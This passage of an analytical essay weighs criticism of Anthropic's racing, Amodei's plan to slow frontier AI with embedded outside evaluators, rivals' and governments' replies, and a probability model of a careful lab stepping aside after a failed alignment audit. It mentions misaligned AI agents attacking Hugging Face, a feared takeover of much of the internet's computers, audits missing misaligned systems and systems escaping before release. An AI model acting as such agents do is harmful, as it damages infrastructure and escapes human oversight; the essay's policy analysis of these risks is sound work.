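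The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book against the race to superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers disagree about almost everything except the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

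Anthropic's own documents give some support to the charge of racing. According to Mint, the company's filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Claude reportedly made more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September. The charge about pledges rests on the policy change in February. Anthropic announced that change openly and defended it at length, so it is unfair to say it was made "quietly", though the word fits some of the smaller changes better. The charge about lobbying is the hardest to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic worked to weaken bills in California and New York, but a company may try to change a bill because it is badly written, not only because it is strict.

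The signers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company, though they say its rivals are racing too. They don't claim that Anthropic is less careful than those rivals, and one signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the institute whose *AI Safety Index* ranks it first. Their statement therefore leaves open whether it matters who builds human-level AI first. They argue against trusting a company with power because it means well.

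Its practical effect is uncertain. If it persuaded safety-minded people to leave Anthropic but did not influence other companies, it could help a less careful lab take the lead. Some of the signers also have their own AI companies, and those who want faster progress might welcome that result. But if the public stops accepting good intentions as a substitute for safeguards, every lab may have to offer more evidence.

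Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the share sale covered in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). A company that size hardly needs money from individual sympathisers, so where they work and what laws they support now matter more. Its new shareholders may also object if it gives up a lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, Amodei in effect answers the charge of racing. He explains that by a "race to the top" he means setting an example, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. On this account, Anthropic's purpose never depended on finishing first.

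However, he admits that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall, despite many mistakes. Outsiders can check some of this record, such as the practices that other companies copied. They can't observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so how much it sped up the field remains a matter of judgement.

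### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Two months before the statement, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

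His plan has three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training methods, report incidents and confirm it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with them.

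Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Slowing down in this way doesn't require anyone to stop training models. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

The evaluators matter most for deciding whom to help. People who want to support the careful lab now have to rely largely on what the labs report about themselves. If every leading lab admitted evaluators who could publish their findings, outsiders could better judge which lab was more attentive. They would also have less reason to choose between the labs, because each lab could trust the others to keep to an agreed limit.

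In the race model, a common limit lets every lab choose more safety without changing their order. If two labs' safety levels both rise by 0.3, both scores fall by 0.3, and the same lab still leads, so the proposal suits a company that is already ahead. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, and above all to giving Amodei that job when his company is winning. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and reportedly telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion in revenue.

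Karpf's objection is a reason not to let Amodei set the limits, but it isn't a reason to go without them. Amodei wants outside evaluators and legislation, so the dispute is partly about who would write the rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also thinks companies should set standards together until laws pass, since legislation takes time. That would give the companies the most influence when the first rules are being written.

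Rivals' responses were a rough test of Karnofsky's claim that most of them want to race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but expected companies to continue research at the same speed and withhold what they developed from the public. Musk's version would do little about systems that escape before release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the idea, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

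Karnofsky had said that the others would not slow down even if everyone else did. The heads of the largest companies now say, at least in public, that they would. Public support is easy to give, though, and someone who agrees to slow down together could still be delighted if a rival slowed down alone. Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence, because outsiders can see whether he keeps it.

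Governments were less willing. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given the Chinese government some reason for suspicion. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. He recommends caution and coordination among companies, but he still wants the right side to win the competition between countries. Still, later that September the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with the companies called for steps similar to embedded evaluators.

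### Letting another lab overtake

A careful lab that is ahead could also stop, share its safety research and let a rival overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt any chief executive would do this, but they think it may look obviously right in hindsight, just as people now admire those who refused to take part in an atrocity even though others would have taken their place.

The option makes more sense because a careful lab can be unlucky. The researchers who extended the story of Magma note that a lab that invests less in safety will sometimes build the better aligned system, for instance because it happened to choose a more fruitful method. They suggest that labs agree in advance to deploy whichever system is most aligned, no matter who built it.

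In their example, one company has a 10% chance of aligning its system and another has a 4% chance. Suppose the first company audits its system but has no time to retrain it, and the audit, as in an earlier example, passes every aligned system and misses 30% of misaligned ones. The system will fail the audit 63% of the time. If the company deploys it regardless, the chance of an aligned outcome is 10%. If the company steps aside whenever its system fails, and the other company deploys instead, the chance rises to 12.5%. If it also hands over its methods, and these raise the other company's chance of alignment to 10%, the total is about 16%.

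Stepping aside is also worthwhile when alignment is easier. In the middling case, where Lab A has a 73% chance of building an aligned system and Lab B has a 27% chance, the same rule raises the chance that the first system is aligned from 73% to 78%. Lab A would step aside only about 19% of the time, because it would usually succeed at alignment. So a lab could try to be first and still be ready to give up its place if its own tests went badly. Someone who supports the lab because it is careful should want it to be ready to do this, since a lab that would deploy a system after a failed audit is much less worth supporting.

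The calculation assumes that Lab B's chance of success doesn't depend on why Lab A failed. If alignment is harder than anyone thought, Lab B will probably fail for the same reason, and Lab A would do better to use its remaining time to warn governments. Lab B might also ignore the methods it receives.

Deploying the world's most capable AI would bring great prestige, which makes first place hard to give up. The researchers who proposed the agreement therefore think it would help to make holding back a dangerous system more prestigious. Binding arrangements made before any lab knows whether it will have to give way would probably help more. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a weaker promise than stepping aside if its own system turns out to be unsafe, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible and still have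 built an unsafe system.
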